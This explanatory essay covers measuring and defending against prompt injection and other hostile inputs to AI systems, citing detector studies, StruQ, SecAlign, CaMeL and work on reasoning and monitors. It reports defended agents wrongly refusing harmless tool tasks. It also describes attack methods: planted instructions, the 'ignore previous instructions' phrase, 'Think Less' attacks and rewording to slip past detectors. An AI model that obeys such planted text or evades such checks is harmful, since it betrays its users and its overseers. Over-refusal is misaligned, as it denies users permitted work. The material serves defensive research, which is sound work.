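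| | Attacks | Harmless inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 506 | 994 | 1,500 |
| Not flagged | 127 | 98,373 | 98,500 |
| Total | 633 | 99,367 | 100,000 |

About two in three flags are false alarms, even though the detector clears 99% of harmless inputs. Harmless inputs are so much more common than attacks that the 1% flagged by mistake outnumber the 80% of attacks the detector catches.

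#### How precisely must the operator know the false-alarm rate?

When attacks are rare, the estimate depends heavily on *f*. If the detector flagged 0.5% of harmless inputs, the same overall flag rate of 1.5% would imply that 1.26% of inputs were attacks. If it flagged 1.5% of harmless inputs, that rate would imply no attacks. To measure a false-alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points, an operator needs about 38,000 inputs known to be harmless.

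Published error rates are rarely that precise, and they may not apply to ordinary traffic. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) tested six language models as detectors on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. The models caught 79% to 89% of the harmful requests. One flagged 9% of the harmless requests, and another flagged 27%. An operator who put 9% into the formula with a flag rate of 1.5% would get a negative share of attacks. This is probably because the test contains borderline requests, which are much easier to mistake for attacks than most of what users write. The operator should therefore measure *f* on harmless inputs from the same deployment.

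Someone also has to decide which inputs are harmless. Lee (2026), in *Inference-Layer Security*, notes that no public labeled dataset of hostile use exists, and simulates one. Lee's detector scored 0.993 out of 1 against the true labels, but only 0.313 against the incomplete labels that a company's safety team would have. If the labels miss many attacks, correct flags get counted as false alarms, which makes the estimate of *f* too high and the corrected share of attacks too low. The simulation can't show how large this problem is at any real company.

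A more direct check is to label a random sample of the flagged inputs. If 169 of 500 are attacks, then at least 0.51% of all inputs are attacks, with a margin of error of about 0.06 points. This requires no separate estimate of *t* or *f*. The estimate leaves out attacks that were not flagged, which are hard to sample because, in this example, only about one unflagged input in 780 is an attack.

### Why the share of hostile inputs isn't enough

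Two deployments with the same share of hostile inputs can face very different risks. In one, the hostile inputs might be old pranks that nobody updates, while in the other, people might revise their attacks every day to steal money. An operator therefore also needs to know how much senders adapt, how long they persist, what they gain and how much harm an error does.

Piet and colleagues trained a detector on jailbreaks from one month of 2023 and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Operators can do the same test by keeping an old detector running and tracking the share of newly confirmed attacks it misses. However, Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector, so the senders in this dataset were not responding to it. Attackers who did know might adapt faster.

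Khodayari and colleagues studied how long instructions persist by looking for older copies of the affected pages in the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an instruction, as did 93.1% of those with a copy from three months earlier. Many current instructions are therefore old, but these figures don't show that most instructions last, because the search began with instructions that had survived until October 2025. In January 2026, the researchers revisited the pages with instructions in HTML elements, rather than in headers, comments or metadata, and found that about 34% of those instructions had disappeared. Users can persist too. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, traces an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning back to the first week of July.

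A sender who profits from success has more reason to keep trying than a prankster, who may never check whether the prank worked. Techniques that get past some safeguards can also reduce that profit by making the model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two evasion techniques to Claude Opus 4, its accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

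**Harm from an error.** The sender's gain and the victim's loss can differ greatly. Someone who deletes a company's files as a joke gains almost nothing, but the company could lose months of work.

### Combining the measurements into an expected loss

For each kind of hostile input, let *n* be the expected number in a given period, *p* the chance that one succeeds despite all safeguards, and *L* the average loss from a success. Safeguards also cause false refusals, which reject harmless requests that look harmful. If there are *h* harmless inputs, a share *f* of them is refused and each refusal costs *r*, then:

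expected loss = sum of (n × p × L) over all kinds + h × f × r

Suppose a company's assistant receives a million inputs a month, with these invented numbers:

| Kind of hostile input | Number | Chance of success | Loss per success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pranks on web pages | 5,000 | 1% | $0.50 | $25 |
| Sellers promoting their own products | 1,000 | 4% | $5 | $200 |
| Attempts to obtain customer files | 20 | 1% | $50,000 | $10,000 |

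About 0.6% of inputs are hostile. Only one hostile input in 300 is an attempt to obtain files, but these attempts cause 98% of the expected loss from attacks. Counting all hostile inputs together would therefore direct most of the attention to the pranks. If the safeguards refuse 1% of harmless inputs and each refusal costs 10 cents, false refusals add about $994.

The expected loss also depends on how senders respond to their chance of success. Suppose a stolen set of files is worth $20,000 to the thief and an attempt costs $50. With a 1% chance of success, each attempt brings in $200 on average, so thieves have reason to make more of them. If they made 200 attempts a month and doubled their success rate by learning from failures, the expected loss would rise from $10,000 to $200,000. If better safeguards lowered the chance of success to 0.2%, an attempt would bring in only $40 on average,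 less than it costs. Thieves would then have reason to stop, so the loss would fall by a larger proportion than the success rate. Estimating the loss from persistent senders who get better with each attempt requires a separate estimate of success by number of attempts.

An average also doesn't show how irregular the losses are. If there are 20 independent attempts a month, each with a 1% chance of success, 82% of months would pass without a theft. More than half of three-month periods would also have none, and the operator might wrongly conclude that the risk was negligible.

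### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

The chance that an input causes a failure is hardest to estimate when it is very small. If none of 1,000 test inputs causes a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or about 3,000 failures in a million similar inputs.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of a small test by measuring how close each input comes to causing a failure. Their method has four steps:

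1. For each test input, estimate the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behavior, either from the model's own token probabilities or by sampling many responses. Even an input that seems to have failed may have a probability of one in a million.
2. Convert each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of *n*, where one input in *n* scores at least that high.
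4. Extend the line to the number of inputs expected in deployment and convert the score back into a probability.

For example, suppose the most dangerous 1 in 100 inputs each have at least a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and the most dangerous 1 in 1,000 each have at least a one-in-10,000 chance. On a straight line through these two points, −log *p* shrinks by a third each time the number of inputs grows tenfold. The forecast minimum failure probabilities are about 0.2% for the most dangerous 1 in 10,000 inputs, 1.7% for the most dangerous 1 in 100,000, and 6.5% for the most dangerous one in a million. A test of 1,000 inputs with one response each would almost certainly have found no failure.

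Many small probabilities can also add up to a likely failure, as they do over repeated attempts, even if no single input looks dangerous.

#### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 inputs to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 inputs. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores had an average error of a factor of about 250.

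The direction of the errors also matters, because an underestimate can lead a developer to release an unsafe model. The main method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the simpler one in 72%.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but is often extremely small. In a smaller test that sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They correctly predicted whether any input would have a failure probability above one half 75% of the time.

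The method has been tested only on deployments up to about a thousand times as large as the test, and a popular model receives far more inputs than that. Because the line depends on ten scores, a different random sample of test inputs can noticeably change the forecast.

A more serious limit is that Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment inputs from the same source, and their simulated attackers didn't adapt. Real attackers can search for the inputs most likely to cause a failure instead of coming across them by chance. A thousand deliberate attempts could therefore turn up a failure that was forecast to appear only after a million random ones. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast on live traffic, which would at least account for new kinds of attack that had already appeared.

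## Can a system tell hostile inputs from harmless ones?

If a system could recognize hostile inputs, it could use a shortcut on ordinary inputs and reason carefully or refuse when an input looked hostile. This would keep most of the shortcut's speed while limiting the losses from a small number of attacks.

A system that stops using shortcuts on hostile inputs has to judge whether an input looks hostile before working through it, so that judgment may itself rely on cues. Many attacks contain a phrase like "ignore previous instructions", but so do tutorials about attacks. Attackers can also leave the phrase out once they learn that it triggers closer analysis.

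### Defenses that learn what attacks look like

A common defense against hidden instructions is to fine-tune a model on examples of attacks and harmless prompts. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate marked fields and trains the model to obey only the instruction field. SecAlign trains the model to prefer safe responses over hijacked ones. But the attacks in the training examples usually come late in the prompt and use a few typical phrases, so a model can learn these patterns instead of learning who is entitled to give it instructions.

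Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested for this with harmless prompts in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*. They applied both defenses to two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and put two unrelated exam questions in each prompt. The table shows how often the models failed to answer each of the two questions when they came from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

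| | First question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% |
| Mistral, undefended | 2.7% | 2.3% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% |

Li, Yu and colleagues summarize this as a rise in the rejection rate from below 10% to as much as 90%. The largest increase over an undefended model is about 87 percentage points, for Mistral with SecAlign. They count any response without a recognizable answer as a rejection, including garbled or missing answers and explicit refusals.

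The Mistral results are better evidence of a shortcut than the 90% for Llama. In the Llama prompts, the second question was in the field reserved for data, where a defended model is supposed to ignore instructions. The Mistral prompts had both questions in the same instruction field, so the defended models should have answered both. In another test with five questions per prompt, undefended Mistral kept answering throughout, while the StruQ version increasingly stopped responding from the second question on.

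#### Trigger words and unfamiliar topics

The second headline result, that a single trigger word raises false refusals by up to 50%, is misleading. The figure is again in percentage points, and the largest increase came from LakeraGuard, a separate detector that screens prompts before they reach a model. LakeraGuard flagged 9.1% of ordinary harmless prompts and 58.5% of harmless prompts containing three trigger words, not one. The two sets also differed in other ways. When the researchers removed the trigger words from the second set, LakeraGuard still flagged 47.7% of it, so the words explain only about 11 points of the increase.

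Another detector, ProtectAIv2, depended more on the trigger words. Removing them lowered its false alarm rate from 53.9% to 23.8%. When the fine-tuned models classified the same prompts as attacks or not, they flagged at most 15.9% of those with trigger words.

The third claim, that accuracy drops by up to 40% on topics outside the defense training, has the weakest support. The largest average drop in this test is from 31.6% to 12.8%, which is 18.8 points or a relative drop of 59%, and neither figure matches the claimed 40%. Three of the four averages for defended models are also within 0.1 points of the same models' scores in the two-question test, so much of the apparent effect of topic may be an effect of position. On the first of the two MMLU questions, where position should matter least, the defenses lowered accuracy by 8 to 16 points.

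The position effect in Mistral and the word effect in ProtectAIv2 show that defenses can learn shortcuts, but not that every defense does or that the effect is usually as large as the headline figures.

### Agents that fail on harmless tasks

A wrong refusal can do more harm in an agent than in a model that only answers questions, because one refused step may make the whole task fail. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) gave defended and undefended agents 97 harmless tasks from AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated email, banking, travel and messaging tools. They added attack-like phrases to some of the tool results, and separately examined each agent's first step, before it had read any tool results.

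| | Valid first step | Finished within ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, undefended | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 with Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral, undefended | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

SecAlign models often refused to use the tools. Asked to find a quarterly report in a folder, one replied that it couldn't access files, although it had a tool for listing them. StruQ models mostly wrote commands that the software couldn't parse. These failures happened before the models had read any outside text that could have seemed suspicious, so the training had damaged their basic ability to use tools.

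Li and Zhao call these failures unrecoverable because an agent that retries makes the same mistake again. That description fits Mistral with SecAlign, which ran out of steps on 99% of the tasks, but not Llama with StruQ, which failed the first step on 77% of tasks and still finished 80% of them.

This damage is avoidable. An agent using Meta SecAlign, a newer defense, finished nearly as many tasks as the undefended Llama agent, though the comparison isn't exact because the defended agent's base model was slightly newer. The older defenses may have done worse because they were trained on single questions and answers, which contain no tool use and so don't help preserve that ability.

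Li and Zhao also report that defended models became worse at refusing attacks. On 289 difficult hostile prompts, undefended Llama 3 refused 82.7%, compared with 37.4% for the StruQ version and 26.7% for SecAlign. False refusals of technical documentation containing words like "bypass" and "override" also rose, from zero to 70.5% for StruQ and 24.6% for SecAlign. The loss of refusals is a real drawback, but it is weak evidence about how the models handle hidden instructions, because many of the hostile prompts were direct requests for harmful help, such as asking for realistic dialogue about exploits for a novel. StruQ and SecAlign train a model to follow instructions in the instruction field and ignore those in the data field, not to judge whether a user's request is harmful.

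### Detectors on unfamiliar inputs

An operator can run a separate detector in front of the model without changing the model itself. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compared several kinds of detector, from a simple word-frequency model to fine-tuned language models such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa. They trained the detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on similar prompts and on three unfamiliar collections. The table shows the share of attacks that the two highlighted detectors in each test caught when they falsely flagged 5% of harmless prompts.

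| Test prompts | Attacks caught |
|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 94–96% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 52–59% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with trigger words | 54–60% |
| A standard collection of injections | 24–31% |

DeBERTa had the best overall score on the second collection, and the word-frequency model had the best on the third. The word-frequency model's score is surprising because the harmless prompts in the third collection were included to fool detectors that react to particular words. The attacks must have had other distinctive wording.

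LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf detector, also did poorly, catching only 0.3% of the attacks in the collection with trigger words at the same 5% false-alarm rate. It uses a ProtectAI classifier, apparently the same one that relied heavily on trigger words in tests by Li, Yu and colleagues.

Larger and more varied training data would probably improve these results. However, the results in the table are optimistic because Akinrele and Gowda used each test set's labels to set a separate threshold for 5% false alarms. An operator who reused a threshold from older data could get many more false alarms or catch fewer attacks. Even a 5% false-alarm rate would be high for ordinary traffic, where harmless inputs can far outnumber attacks, as the earlier false-alarm calculation showed.

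### Does extra reasoning protect a model?

Even if the switch works, the system still needs something safer to switch to. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba et al., 2025) tested whether o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models, are safer when they reason more. In one task, the models solved arithmetic problems and were told to ignore any text between two tags. The attacker could write anything there and tried, for example, to make the model answer 42. In another task, the models answered questions from a web page that contained planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED".

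For a fixed amount of effort by the attacker, the success rate usually fell toward zero as the models reasoned longer, even though they had no special training against these attacks. Forty human testers also needed more attempts to make o1-preview break a content rule when it reasoned longer, averaging 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest.

There were several exceptions:

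- **Ambiguous requests.** Longer reasoning didn't help when an attacker could rephrase a harmful request until it was unclear whether an answer would break the rules. One attack turned a request for help hiding dangerous plans into a general question about online privacy.
- **A little reasoning.** On some tasks, attacks first became more successful and only later less so. Giving seven times the correct answer, for instance, requires the model to work out the answer first.
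- **Attacks on the reasoning itself.** In a "Think Less" attack, the prompt persuades the model to reason only briefly, which makes it easier to mislead. An operator can watch for unusually short reasoning.

Zaremba and colleagues add that a model must be able to distinguish the parts of its input and must have been taught clear rules. Reasoning then helps it apply those rules to an unfamiliar case, but reasoning can't supply a rule that nobody has written.

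#### Later results for and against

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found much the same pattern in 12 open-weight models. In one test, the prompt told QwQ-32B not to follow instructions in the data. When the model could use 16,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 100, the share of planted instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to 75%. The extra reasoning made little difference on openly harmful requests.

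Reasoning helps more when the harm is hard to see. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) scattered the parts of a harmful request through a long text. The share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high, though going from medium to high more than doubled the length of the reasoning. The model has to put the request together before it can recognize it as harmful, and a quick reading easily misses the connection.

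The strongest evidence against a general benefit comes from Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*. They replayed AgentDojo tasks up to when an agent read a planted instruction, then reran the rest several times with and without reasoning.

| | Attacks followed without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 32% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62% | 80% |
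| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 6% | 51% |

The planted instruction posed as a message from the user, so the agent seemed to have two requests from the same person. Zaremba's and Wu's models had been told which text to ignore, which could explain much of the difference. Nemotron's result might also be a case of the initial rise, if the model without reasoning was too weak to carry out the attacker's task, but this explanation is less plausible for Gemini. Nemotron and Gemini both continued from steps that Qwen had taken, which may have made their behavior less typical.

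Extended reasoning also had mixed effects on attacks against Claude models, according to secondary accounts of Anthropic's tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a third-party summary, reports that a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a computer succeeded 17.8% of the time with extended reasoning and 20.0% without. HackerNoon reports that extended reasoning raised the rate from 14.8% to 21.7% in other tests. In the computer tests, the choice of model mattered far more than reasoning. Attacks on Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.43% of the time with extended reasoning and 0.39% without.

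This agrees with *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), which found that extra reasoning adds more protection to models that are already robust. Operators should therefore measure the effect on their own model before relying on extra reasoning for safety.

#### What the input alone can reveal

Jia and colleagues also measured how much of an attack's outcome was already determined when the agent read the planted instruction. For Qwen3-8B, the situation up to that point accounted for 91% of the variation in whether the attack succeeded when the model didn't use reasoning, but only 62% when it did. The remaining 38% depended on how the reasoning happened to go, so no detector that saw only the input could have predicted it.

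A monitor could read the reasoning instead, but this works only if the monitor is good enough. In the banking tasks, after reading the first 30% of the reasoning, GPT-4o was close to chance at predicting which runs would follow the attack. Stronger monitors came much closer to the best possible prediction. Some runs were very hard to catch this way. In one, the agent followed a planted instruction to change a password, though the first half of its reasoning never mentioned the instruction.

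Longer reasoning can create another problem if outsiders can see it. Wu and colleagues found that R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning was free of material from planted instructions about 90% of the time with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time with 16,000. This does little harm if only the final answer has any effect, but it can matter if the reasoning contains secrets or can trigger tool calls.

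### Defenses that don't need to recognize an attack

Some defenses treat all text from an untrusted source the same way, whether or not it looks hostile. An attacker then gains nothing by making the text look harmless.

#### Marking where text came from

The software that assembles a prompt can label which parts came from the operator, the user and a web page. The model then needs only one rule, never to follow instructions in text labeled as coming from a web page. StruQ and SecAlign are based on this idea, and the shortcuts their models learn are a failure of training more than of the idea. A model that learns to ignore whatever comes late will still follow the rule on the training data, because the late text there is also the untrusted text.

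Li and Zhao report that these defenses reject over 90% of attacks in simple tests with one question and one answer. In their agent tests, the defenses reduced task completion by amounts ranging from 1 point for Meta SecAlign to 49.5 points for SecAlign on Mistral. Even perfect separation wouldn't protect a model from forged signs of authority.

#### Limiting what untrusted text can trigger

Labels work only if the model follows them. A stricter defense uses ordinary software to limit what the model can do. For example, the software could block payments to anyone the user hasn't named, so that an instruction hidden in an invoice couldn't add a new recipient.

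*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents a general version called CaMeL. One model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any outside text. A second model reads the outside text but has no tools. The software tracks where each piece of data came from and blocks actions that break a security policy. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with these guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

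The loss is moderate, but it falls mainly on tasks where outside text has to determine what happens next. For example, "Do what my manager asks in this email" is a reasonable request, but such a system can't distinguish it from an injection. Outside text can also mislead the second model about facts, so a false invoice amount might get through.

Checking the agent's actions is a looser alternative. When Jia and colleagues showed GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 the user's request, the outside text and the agent's tool calls, both models separated planted calls from requested ones almost perfectly, scoring 0.97 to 1.00 where 0.5 is chance. GPT-4o did much worse. This check still requires recognizing an attack, but it relies on what the agent is about to do rather than how the text is worded. By that point, the only option left is to block the call.

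#### Training for the same answer with and without a cue

Consistency training targets false cues rather than hidden instructions. A developer records a model's answer to a question, adds an irrelevant cue such as a user's suggestion of a wrong answer, and trains the model to respond as it did without the cue. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using one kind of cue in training. On new tasks, the training reduced biased reasoning from that cue by 86% in relative terms, and from other kinds of cue by an average of 37%. This suggests that the model learned some general resistance to cues, but mostly learned to resist the kind it was trained on.

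The method is only as good as the model's original answers. If a model already follows a shortcut without the added cue, training it to repeat its answers will preserve the shortcut. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* examines this danger.

The training also discards useful information when the cue is relevant. In the earlier experiment with attributed answers, a model trained to ignore the expert completely would avoid a loss of about 20 points when the expert was wrong, but give up a gain of 35 points when the expert was right. The training is therefore better suited to cues that anyone can fake than to cues that someone has verified.

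### When is switching worthwhile?

How much a detector helps depends more on what the system does with flagged inputs than on the detector itself. In an earlier example, a shortcut was right on 95% of honest inputs and 10% of fakes, while careful reasoning was right on 90% of both. The table applies these rates to 9,600 honest inputs and 400 fakes. The detector wrongly flags 5% of the honest inputs, and refusing an honest input counts as an error.

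| Policy | Errors on honest inputs | Errors on fakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the shortcut | 480 | 360 | 840 |
| Always reason carefully | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |
| Reason about flagged inputs; detector catches 80% of fakes | 504 | 104 | 608 |
| Reason about flagged inputs; detector catches 30% | 504 | 264 | 768 |
| Reason about flagged inputs; detector catches none | 504 | 360 | 864 |
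| Refuse flagged inputs; detector catches 80% | 936 | 72 | 1,008 |

A poor detector is still useful if the model only reasons more carefully about flagged inputs, because a false alarm then does little harm. If the model refuses flagged inputs instead, even the good detector leads to more errors than using the shortcut on everything. Refusal makes more sense where reasoning doesn't protect the model, as with Gemini 2.5 Flash in the AgentDojo tests, or where one successful attack would be very harmful.

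If an error on a fake does more than about seven times as much harm as an ordinary error, reasoning carefully about every input is better than using the good detector to decide when to do so. The main argument against reasoning carefully about every input is delay. If careful reasoning takes 30 seconds longer, using it only on flagged inputs, which are 8% of the total in this example, adds an average of 2.4 seconds per input instead of 30.

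#### Senders who learn what triggers the switch

These numbers hold only if senders don't adapt to the detector. With the good detector, a fake succeeds 26% of the time. Rewording it to avoid the detector raises that to 90%, and if all senders did this, the system would make 864 errors, slightly more than with no detector. More senders would also find faking worthwhile. Attackers can also keep trying. The trade publication VentureBeat reported in 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without additional safeguards and 57.1% with them.

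Senders can also trigger the switch deliberately. If certain words make a system refuse a document, a seller could post them in reviews of a competitor's product, and the system would stop reading those reviews. This is another reason for a system to reason carefully after a false alarm rather than refuse.

An operator can make the switch harder to learn by adding random checks. If the system also reasons carefully about a random half of the unflagged inputs, a reworded fake succeeds only 50% of the time, however well its wording avoids the detector. The checks add delay and, with these accuracies, cause a few more errors on honest inputs.

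The system can also decide how carefully to reason based on the action it is about to take. It might summarize any web page quickly but reason carefully, or ask the user, before every payment, deletion or message to a new address. Even if an attacker rewords an instruction to look harmless, stealing money still requires a payment, which triggers the check. This doesn't help when the attacker only wants the model to repeat a false claim, because the harmful output looks like any other answer.
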